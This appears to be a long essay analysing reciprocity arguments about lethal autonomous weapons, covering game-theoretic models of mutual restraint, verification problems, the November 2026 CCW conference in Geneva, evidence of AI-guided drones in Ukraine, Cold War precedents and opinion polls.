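One way to sort the rules is to ask whether breaking them would wrong anybody if no state had ever agreed to them.

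| Rule | What it rests on | If the enemy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not aim autonomous weapons at civilians, the wounded or people surrendering | Those people's own claim not to be killed | It still binds |
| Check that each target is military, and call off the attack if it isn't | The same claim | It still binds |
| Let a weapon search for no more than a fixed time, over a fixed area | A duty to keep control of it, with figures that states choose | The figures may change, but the duty remains |
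| Accept an agreed radio signal as surrender to a drone | Agreement on the signal | The signal may fall out of use, but troops who give up still have to be spared |
| Do not own more than a set number, or test without notice | Agreement | It may lapse |
| Do not let a weapon choose radars or empty vehicles as targets | Agreement | It may lapse |
| Do not let a weapon choose soldiers as targets | Disputed | Depends on the reason for the rule |

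The minister's neighbour has broken the last rule, and people who support that rule for different reasons should give the minister different advice. If they object because the drones kill farmers and wounded men by mistake, the neighbour's conduct is irrelevant, but a drone that made far fewer such mistakes would remove the objection. If killing by machine is wrong in itself, neither the neighbour's conduct nor better engineering makes any difference. If the rule only spares soldiers a particular kind of weapon, as Walzer says of gas, it is a convention, and the neighbour's breach bears on whether the minister must still follow it.

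The appeal to dignity may also rest partly on convention. Nagel accepts that custom helps determine what counts as respect for an enemy. If people find death by autonomous weapon degrading mainly because it is new and strange, the feeling may fade as more armies use such weapons. Campaigners who rely on public revulsion therefore have good reason to want a treaty before that happens.

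## The case for restraint on condition that the other side restrains itself

A limit that rests only on agreement, such as a cap on how many drones each side owns, may lapse once one side breaks it. Supporters of conditional restraint see this as an advantage, because a state that holds back only as long as its rival does gives the rival a selfish reason to hold back too, and neither has to trust the other's goodwill. The counterpart to "they do it, so we may" is "we won't if they won't", and a government that says it arms only because its rival does ought to find that offer attractive.

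Such a bargain can only cover conduct that would be lawful without it. The minister can therefore threaten to buy the same drones as the neighbour, but not to fire on the neighbour's farmers.

### How repetition makes restraint possible

Suppose that the minister and the neighbour are in a prisoner's dilemma and each decide once a year whether to field the drones, with these payoffs:

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour fields drones |
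|---|---|---|
| **Minister holds back** | 3 each | Minister 0, neighbour 5 |
| **Minister fields drones** | Minister 5, neighbour 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to cheat while the other side holds back (5), R for the reward of mutual restraint (3), P for the punishment when both cheat (1) and S for the sucker's payoff from holding back alone (0). If the two sides play only once, the minister does better by fielding drones whatever the neighbour does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour fields them too. The neighbour reasons the same way, so both field drones and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

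If they face each other every year, cheating now can cost something later. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats, and then fields drones for ever. A state that always holds back gets 3 a year, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is stable if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that into R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, and so

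δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Each state has to value next year at least half as much as this one, and δ includes the chance that the rivalry will last until then. A state that expects to win or lose a war within months has little reason to worry about retaliation after that. The required δ also rises with the temptation, T. If the drones were so decisive that T was 21, δ would have to be at least 0.9. Such a bargain therefore suits a long peacetime rivalry much better than a war that one breach might win.

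A high enough δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both sides fielding drones every year is also a stable outcome, because neither gains by stopping alone. The argument for restraint fails if both sides know which year will be the last. Neither can punish cheating in that year, so both will cheat. That removes the reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

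Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If the neighbour needs *k* years to notice that the minister has cheated, the minister collects 5 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δ to the power *k* ≥ 0.5. With a two-year delay, δ must be at least about 0.71, and with a five-year delay, at least about 0.87.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Permanent retaliation is a dangerous policy when people make mistakes. A drone may lose its link and attack a target its operator never chose, or an intelligence analyst may mistake a piloted drone for an autonomous one. If either side then retaliates permanently, one error leaves both with a payoff of 1 a year from then on.

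Tit for tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous around 1980, is a milder policy. Each side starts by holding back and then copies the other's last move. But this policy also copes badly with errors. Suppose the minister's army fields drones by mistake while the neighbour holds back. The next year the neighbour fields drones and the minister holds back, and they keep swapping each year until someone makes another mistake. That second mistake may return both sides to restraint, or it may leave both fielding drones until there is a third.

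Each year, the two sides' moves can combine in four ways. Copying only swaps their moves, and errors turn restraint into a breach as often as they turn a breach into restraint, so in the long run the two sides spend a quarter of their time in each combination. Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, down from 3 and the same as if each side chose its moves by tossing a coin. Rarer errors slow the decline, but the average still ends up at 2.25.

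The remedy is to let some breaches go unanswered. Suppose one move in twenty goes wrong, and each side chooses not to retaliate against a breach one time in three. A single mistake then leads to two retaliations on average, whereas under strict tit for tat only another mistake can end the cycle of retaliation. The long-run payoff rises to about 2.86.

Too much forgiveness invites cheating. A neighbour who cheats every second year against this policy gets 5 in the year of the breach. The next year it gets 3 if the minister forgives and 0 if not, which averages 1 when the minister forgives one time in three. That comes to 3 a year, the same as it would get by never cheating. If the minister forgave more often, the neighbour would do better by cheating regularly. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out this limit in 1992.

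In practice, governments can forgive by asking for an explanation before they respond, or by responding with less than the other side did. Both require a quick way to talk to the rival and some confidence about what it did.

### When both sides would rather hold back

The assurance game that Brecher and colleagues in effect described is better known as a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. A hunter who suspects that the others will run off after a hare is better off chasing one too.

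Changing T from 5 to 2 turns the minister's problem into a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is now worth 3 to each side and fielding drones alone is worth only 2, so neither side wants to break an agreement it expects the other to keep, even without threats or a second round. The only reason to field drones is fear that the other side will, and with these payoffs that reason is good enough only if the minister thinks the neighbour is more likely than not to field them.

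The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the minister has to be ready to match the neighbour's drones, because the threat of retaliation keeps the neighbour from fielding them. In a stag hunt, buying drones as a precaution may frighten the neighbour into buying them too, so the minister does better to offer reassurance. But a promise alone may not reassure anyone. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that even a player who means to defect gains if the other cooperates. With these payoffs, a state that plans to field drones gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival fields them too, so it would promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

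A government may want a weapon only because it fears its rival will have it, or because it wants an advantage. One way to tell is to ask whether it would still want the weapon if its rival could never have it. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The article adds that the United States and China both declined to sign a statement on the subject this year. It also describes the fear of restricting oneself while a less scrupulous enemy does not, which is consistent with either motive. Other evidence points to a wish for advantage. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that military powers resisted regulation in 2025 because they feared it could reduce the technology's battlefield advantages.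 In his 2025 National Security Strategy, President Trump vows that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

A government that expects to win an arms race may not fit either game. It may prefer both sides arming to both holding back, and then the other side's threat to match its weapons gives it no reason for restraint.

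### Making a promise credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the problem of reassurance on a much larger scale. They suppose that the United States might build AI powerful enough to dominate every rival, and that a rival might start a war to prevent this. They ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would never use such AI to threaten their survival.

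They see two main obstacles. A promise that would be costly to break today may be cheap to break once the state that made it has become far stronger. They call this the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that leaders who sincerely intend restraint may lose office or change their minds. Patell and Guest then sort the signals a state could send by when it pays for them:

| Signal | When the state pays | Would a state that plans to cheat send it too? |
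|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its word | Yes, unless the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Yes |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yes |
| Reducible cost, such as assets held in escrow | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Yes, unless the loss exceeds the gain from cheating |

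An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding war while it builds up its strength, so it will gladly pay for an expensive gesture. This explains the second and third rows, which may look surprising because people often take such gestures as proof of sincerity. Patell and Guest put more hope in reducible costs, though they admit that nobody has much experience of using them to signal restraint. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", in which a state would make itself unable to do what others fear, for example by building AI that reliably refuses to help. These would be the best reassurance, but developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training.

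They conclude that probably no single measure would be enough, but several together might be, because rivals need only enough reassurance to decide against a preventive war. Similarly, the minister's neighbour doesn't have to be certain that the minister will hold back, as long as it is confident enough to make its own restraint the better choice.

Drones are an easier case in one respect, because cheating on a drone agreement might win some battles but wouldn't bring world domination. An ordinary penalty, such as losing an ally's support, might therefore outweigh the gain. The minister could also train thousands of drone pilots, a reducible cost that armies already understand. The training is expensive and pays off only if the drones keep needing pilots. A rival can see the schools, and the pilots would ease the shortage that is the best military argument for autonomous attack.

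The type shift problem is just as bad for drones. Robert Work's 2016 promise of American restraint did little to constrain Emil Michael ten years later. Even a rival who fully believed Work would have been unwise to base a twenty-year weapons programme on that promise.

### What a rival could check

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, say in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no test exists for AI comparable to those that distinguish weapons that look alike. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the outwardly identical SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. With AI, researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network works, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

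An inspector could read a drone's code and confirm that it waits for a person to choose the target, but the army could load different code that night. The drone would look the same in either mode and fly the same way until it was time to choose a target. Few armies would let a rival read the code anyway, because the rival could learn from it how to fool the weapon.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival has to believe both that the known AI systems can't do what it fears and that no secret ones exist. The second is even harder to check for drones than for the largest AI models, because a hidden data centre uses a great deal of electricity, while a workshop can fit drones with guidance modules that cost a few hundred dollars.

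Rivals can observe the equipment and the people around the weapon. An army that flies thousands of drones a day with human pilots needs thousands of pilots. If its fleet triples and its flying schools don't grow, software has probably taken over some of the pilots' work, though that may only be navigation, with one pilot supervising several drones. A piloted drone usually sends video back by radio, which electronic warfare units can detect. If drones keep finding new targets where no signal gets through, and they trail no cable, they are probably choosing targets themselves. Wreckage shows whether a drone had a transmitter and a computer capable of recognising targets, but not which mode the drone was in.

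Records of an attack could help settle later accusations. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed that armies log the operator's commands and the sensor data for each attack. The army would keep the log secret but immediately deposit a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If another state later complained, the army could open the log and show that it had not changed since the deposit. The hash proves little about an attack that nobody logged, and an army might fake a log before depositing the hash. The scheme would still let an honest state clear itself, which matters a great deal if mistaken accusations can start a feud.

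Negotiators could also base the bargain on things a rival can see. A ban on all autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to verify. A ban on loitering drones with no control link, or on launching them within a set distance of a town, would be much easier to verify, although it would cover some harmless weapons and miss some dangerous ones. States that aren't ready for limits can still exchange information through confidence-building measures, such as announcing tests in advance or reporting accidents, which would at least reduce misreadings. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and they describe such measures as a tool for the meantime.

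Governments could have put some of this into the text their experts adopted in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have mattered most to a bargain, because it is about whether anyone can establish afterwards who or what chose a target.

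### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It had to decide what to do with the experts' text, and any of the 128 member states could block a decision.

Most of the states that took a position wanted to negotiate a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states had called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service JURIST. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within a year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons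 treaty talks* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a civil society group. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of 30 days of talks over two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over observers' rights. Delegations spent the rest of the week arguing over wording. Løvold, who openly supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". On Friday the proposal was for a "framework protocol", though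 nobody seemed sure what that meant. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the screen showed "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither was in the text.

The conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write it, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". It is progress, though limited. The previous mandate, from 2023, covered only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", while the experts must now draft the whole instrument. Because the mandate requires consensus,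 Russia or the United States can still veto the result.

The CCW's consensus rule has some merit for a state that will hold back only if its rivals do, because it can't be bound by a protocol that its main rival blocked. But the rule also lets the least willing state set the terms. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as campaigners did with landmines. If Russia stayed out of such a treaty, neighbours that joined would be accepting limits that Russia had not. Five of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, citing the threat from Russia. Negotiators could instead write a treaty that takes effect only once certain named states have ratified it. No early signatory would then be bound alone, but any of the named states could keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it,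 as holdouts have done with the nuclear test ban.

### The reasons governments gave

JURIST reports that Russia argued existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and pointed to its earlier paper saying the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Løvold adds a hallway rumour that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). None of these reasons refers to an adversary, and if existing law is enough, it is enough whether or not China has drones that hunt people.

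Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). In earlier CCW sessions it argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers do, which again is not an argument from reciprocity. India was one of only four states to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Its formal objections are that a binding treaty is premature and that the talks should stay in the CCW, though it also has obvious reasons to watch what China and Pakistan are building.

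China comes closer to a reciprocity argument. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage", and warned about strategic miscalculation. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. But hardly any weapon an army would want meets all five conditions, so China would be giving up very little.

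Pakistan, which called for a ban as early as 2013, makes the clearest case for mutual restraint. It has warned the states developing these weapons that others will acquire them too, leaving the first developers vulnerable. It told the November conference that the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan also has an interest in stopping a race that India could better afford, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. Ukraine made a similar argument in 2025, when Zelensky asked the General Assembly for global rules and described an arms race that AI was making more destructive than any before it.

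So the two governments that did most to weaken the mandate didn't rest their case on what their rivals were doing, even though American officials constantly cite those rivals when they want to buy weapons. The two positions can be consistent, because a government may think that the law sufficiently limits how it uses a weapon and that, within the law, it has to match its enemies. But it should then explain why it won't discuss a mutual limit that would remove the need to match them. The best answer is that the other side would cheat and nobody could prove it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said roughly that about Russia and China in 2021. It's a serious answer, but a government that believed it would be expected to push for better ways of checking compliance. The word "traceability" was dropped from the September text, which counts against that reading of American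 policy, although Washington may have had other objections to the word, such as secrecy or cost.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could make a bargain without waiting for 126 other states. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In September 2026, after another summit, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A working channel would let each side ask for an explanation before retaliating.

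Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in its November report on the talks that this agreement appeared in no written statement released afterwards.

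An unwritten agreement can still matter if both leaders mean to keep it, but neither side could say what would break this one. If an officer launches a drone into a kill box and it picks out a soldier twenty minutes later, a human was "involved" because the officer launched it. The Pentagon could say the same of any autonomous weapon, and Beijing could say it of nearly any that falls outside its own five conditions. Each government could field drones that choose human targets, believe it was keeping its word, and accuse the other of cheating.

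Britain did not back the Irish-led call in October for a negotiating mandate. It says it will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

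## Claims about an adversary's weapons: their accuracy and their effect on public opinion

Arguments from necessity, from a legal right and from a failed bargain all begin with a claim about what the other side has or does. Voters and members of parliament usually can't check the claim, and the officials who make it are often guessing. American and Soviet officials both got such claims badly wrong during the Cold War. Surveys suggest that these claims influence public opinion even though the public can't usually check them.

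### What American officials expected in 2015

In *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia*, Rugg reports that Robert Work warned a Washington conference in December 2015 that China was investing heavily in robotics and that Russia was preparing to fight on a "roboticized battlefield". Work based his claim about Russia on Gerasimov's remark about fully robotic units. Rugg adds that the company behind Russia's T-14 tank had promised prototype combat robots within two years.

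The remark was weaker evidence of Russian ambition than Work made it sound, because Gerasimov was also worrying about how to fight such units. The passage reflected fear of the United States at least as much as ambition.

Eleven years later, nobody has documented a Russian unit of that kind. Russia's best-known combat robot, the Uran-9, is a small armoured vehicle that a crew drives by remote control. Russian military researchers reported in 2018 that operators kept losing contact with it during trials in Syria. The nearest thing so far to Gerasimov's robotic unit was Ukrainian. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered those machines too.

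Work was right that both countries would pursue autonomy and that some of it would reach the battlefield. But it came on cheap drones with a civilian computer on board, and it isn't clear that Russia, the authoritarian state, fielded it before Ukraine did.

### What investigators have found in Ukraine

The evidence is strongest for guidance in the last seconds of flight, after a pilot has picked the target. Both armies use it and firms sell it openly. There is also decent evidence of weapons that look for radars. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported that Russia had begun fitting its Geran-2 attack drones with a passive radar seeker, a sensor that homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. If the drone can find a radar that nobody picked out beforehand, Russia now has a cheap weapon similar to the Harpy.

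There is much less evidence that software has chosen targets among people. The best-documented case is a small winged Russian drone that hit the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It was heading for a petrol station but crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer made by Nvidia, and that its object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read the code that determined what the drone looked for.

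Ukraine has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other experts can examine code from a wreck, and most claims about autonomous weapons rest on weaker evidence. The evidence doesn't fully support the headlines, however. The drone seems to have been aiming at a petrol station, and three people died when it missed. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the AI system as experimental. The case is good evidence that Russia has let software pick targets in a city full of civilians, which is alarming, but it doesn't show that Russia has fielded drones that hunt people.

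Finding the computer without readable software proves much less, because such a computer can match the ground below to a stored map, keep a missile locked on a target that a person chose, or choose the target itself. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found the same module in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. By November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) was reporting the modules in several types of Russian strike weapon with machine vision. Export rules haven't kept the modules out of Russia. Nvidia doesn't sell them there, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can find them on resale markets.

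This is still more than anyone could show a few years ago. In 2023, Heller thought it was unclear whether Russia's Lancet or Ukraine's Punisher drones had ever attacked fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises both.

### What developers and officials have claimed

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, made a more dramatic claim to New Scientist in June 2026. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the magazine's article, reports his account of a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them without any human decision. The developers say that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers lay in the area afterwards.

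He may be right, but the account has gaps. He dates the test both to about two years earlier and to a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Bodies on a heavily contested battlefield don't show which weapon killed them. Сизов adds that Ukraine has not widely adopted the technology. If the account is true, Ukrainian drones were choosing and killing soldiers years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia, and a Russian general could say "they do it, so we may" with at least as much reason as an American one. The test would also count against Work's idea that authoritarian governments would be more eager to hand decisions to machines.

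An earlier case from Libya shows how such claims become exaggerated. In 2021 a panel of United Nations experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Newspapers around the world reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not established that the drones had killed anyone or had been in autonomous mode. The manufacturer later said that an operator has to approve each attack.

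The evidence on China is weaker still. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no wreckage to examine and rely on parades, exercises and sales brochures. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper was careful to describe only what was advertised, but advertisements are a poor guide to what a drone can do and are not evidence that China's own army uses it that way.

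Vague descriptions make claims about an adversary's weapons harder to judge. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that AI is already embedded in a growing number of deployed weapons, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, but a submarine may use AI only to steer, not to select targets.

At the end of 2026, a minister could fairly tell parliament that Russia uses software to guide many of its drones in the last seconds of flight, and has probably let some of them choose their own targets. The evidence would not support a claim that Russia or China has a fleet of drones that hunt people.

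### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 and the United States 70. That August, John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a missile gap, and he repeated the warning when he ran for president in 1960. The intelligence agencies' estimates were lower, but in early 1960 they still expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

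American analysts had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Moscow would build roughly that many. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, helped mislead them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he couldn't explain why in public without revealing the secret flights.

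By September 1961, satellite photographs had covered enough of the Soviet Union for US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles by then, and more on submarines.

American policy had already changed. Eisenhower had sped up the missile programmes and agreed to base shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no missile gap, and the White House denied the resulting stories. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and twice the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of these missiles.

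In October 1961 the Pentagon announced how far the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Historians usually list Soviet inferiority among his motives, along with the American missiles in Turkey. The Soviet Union then began a real build-up, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

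The United States would have built a large force even without the mistaken estimates, because it wanted one that could survive a surprise attack. But it raced to catch up with a rival that was actually behind, which gave that rival a good reason to speed up its own buildup.

The analysts mistook what the Soviet Union could build for what it had built. Assuming that every Jetson computer found in Russian wreckage had been selecting targets would be the same mistake.

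### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

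Ken Alibek, a doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy director, describes his recruitment in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). An official told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but that the Americans were lying. Alibek replied that he believed this too.

The official makes a complete reciprocity argument in that short conversation, first acknowledging the objection to the work and then answering it with a claim about the enemy that the young doctor could not check.

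The claim was false, although Americans may have helped to spread it. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and historian, argued in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow reports of a secret US biological programme to mislead it. It is hard to say how much difference the reports made. The Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since the 1920s, and some of its leaders may never have believed what recruiters told the staff. Those leaders could have found the story useful simply because it kept scientists doing work they might otherwise have refused.

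The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light gradually. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation that inspected former American weapons sites, and he saw that work there had stopped long before. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report claiming that it had not. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992, the same year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

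Such a visit could have tested the story twenty years earlier, but the Convention provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union would also have had to let Americans visit its plants in return.

### Horowitz, Carpenter and the public conscience

Recruiters made claims about the enemy to win the consent of Alibek's colleagues, and elected governments make similar claims to voters. For more than a decade, researchers have tested how such claims affect public opinion about autonomous weapons.

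Survey research on autonomous weapons began with a legal argument. Campaigners say the weapons violate "the dictates of public conscience" in the Martens clause, the treaty provision that the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on in *Kupreškić*. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans to find out whether people were in fact repelled. About 55 percent opposed the weapons. When asked to explain their answers in their own words, opponents tended to give moral reasons, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces.

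Horowitz answered with two survey experiments, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016. He used a convenience sample of Americans, which didn't necessarily represent the country. Without any context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them, which partly reproduced Carpenter's result. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when he told people that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support for using them rose when he said that they would protect American troops. He concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

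Carpenter made three objections. First, leading questions can get almost any answer, so a survey meant to find out what people think should not prompt them. Second, all of Horowitz's prompts favoured the weapons, and he told nobody to imagine that the weapons would malfunction or kill civilians. Third, "conscience" refers to what people think is right, so an experiment in which fear or self-interest overcomes people's moral objections doesn't show that they had none.

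Horowitz's reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), says that he tested whether context changes attitudes and never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, and they will hear about them from politicians and campaigners who frame the subject to suit themselves. He left out prompts against the weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to see whether that opposition would weaken. He adds that the Martens clause does not rule out weighing costs and benefits.

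Carpenter has the stronger argument about law. If people drop an objection only when frightened, their answer reflects their fear more than their conscience. But Horowitz's design is closer to what happens when a minister tells parliament "they have them", because the minister supplies the prompt and nobody in the chamber has to supply the opposite one. Horowitz overstated his case in a later lecture. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that he told students people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are developing the weapons. Many people have stayed opposed in every poll since then that asked about a rival.

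### Polls that mention a rival

When pollsters don't mention a rival, opponents usually outnumber supporters. An Ipsos survey of 18,795 people in 26 countries found that 61 percent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. Half of the Indian respondents were in favour and Israelis were evenly split, so living next to an armed enemy may increase support. But Brazil, which has no such neighbour, had the third-highest support.

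Two American polls asked about AI weapons, first without mentioning a rival and then mentioning one. Brookings surveyed 2,000 internet users in August 2018. Gallup ran its poll, described in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, in April and May 2025. It covered 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

| Should the United States develop AI weapons? | Support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer |
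|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, no rival mentioned | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| Brookings, if adversaries already are | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup, no rival mentioned | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other, though the polls were seven years apart. Strong support in the Gallup poll roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent. Gallup's first result is almost identical to Horowitz's from 2016, even though AI had improved greatly in between and drones had come to dominate a European war. The samples and wording differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

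Neither poll was an experiment. Brookings asked the same people both questions, and Gallup appears to have done so too. People who have just said no and are then asked to suppose that adversaries have the weapons can tell that the pollster expects the new fact to matter. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the AI commission he had chaired. This may help explain why the poll asked about rivals, but it is no reason to doubt the figures.

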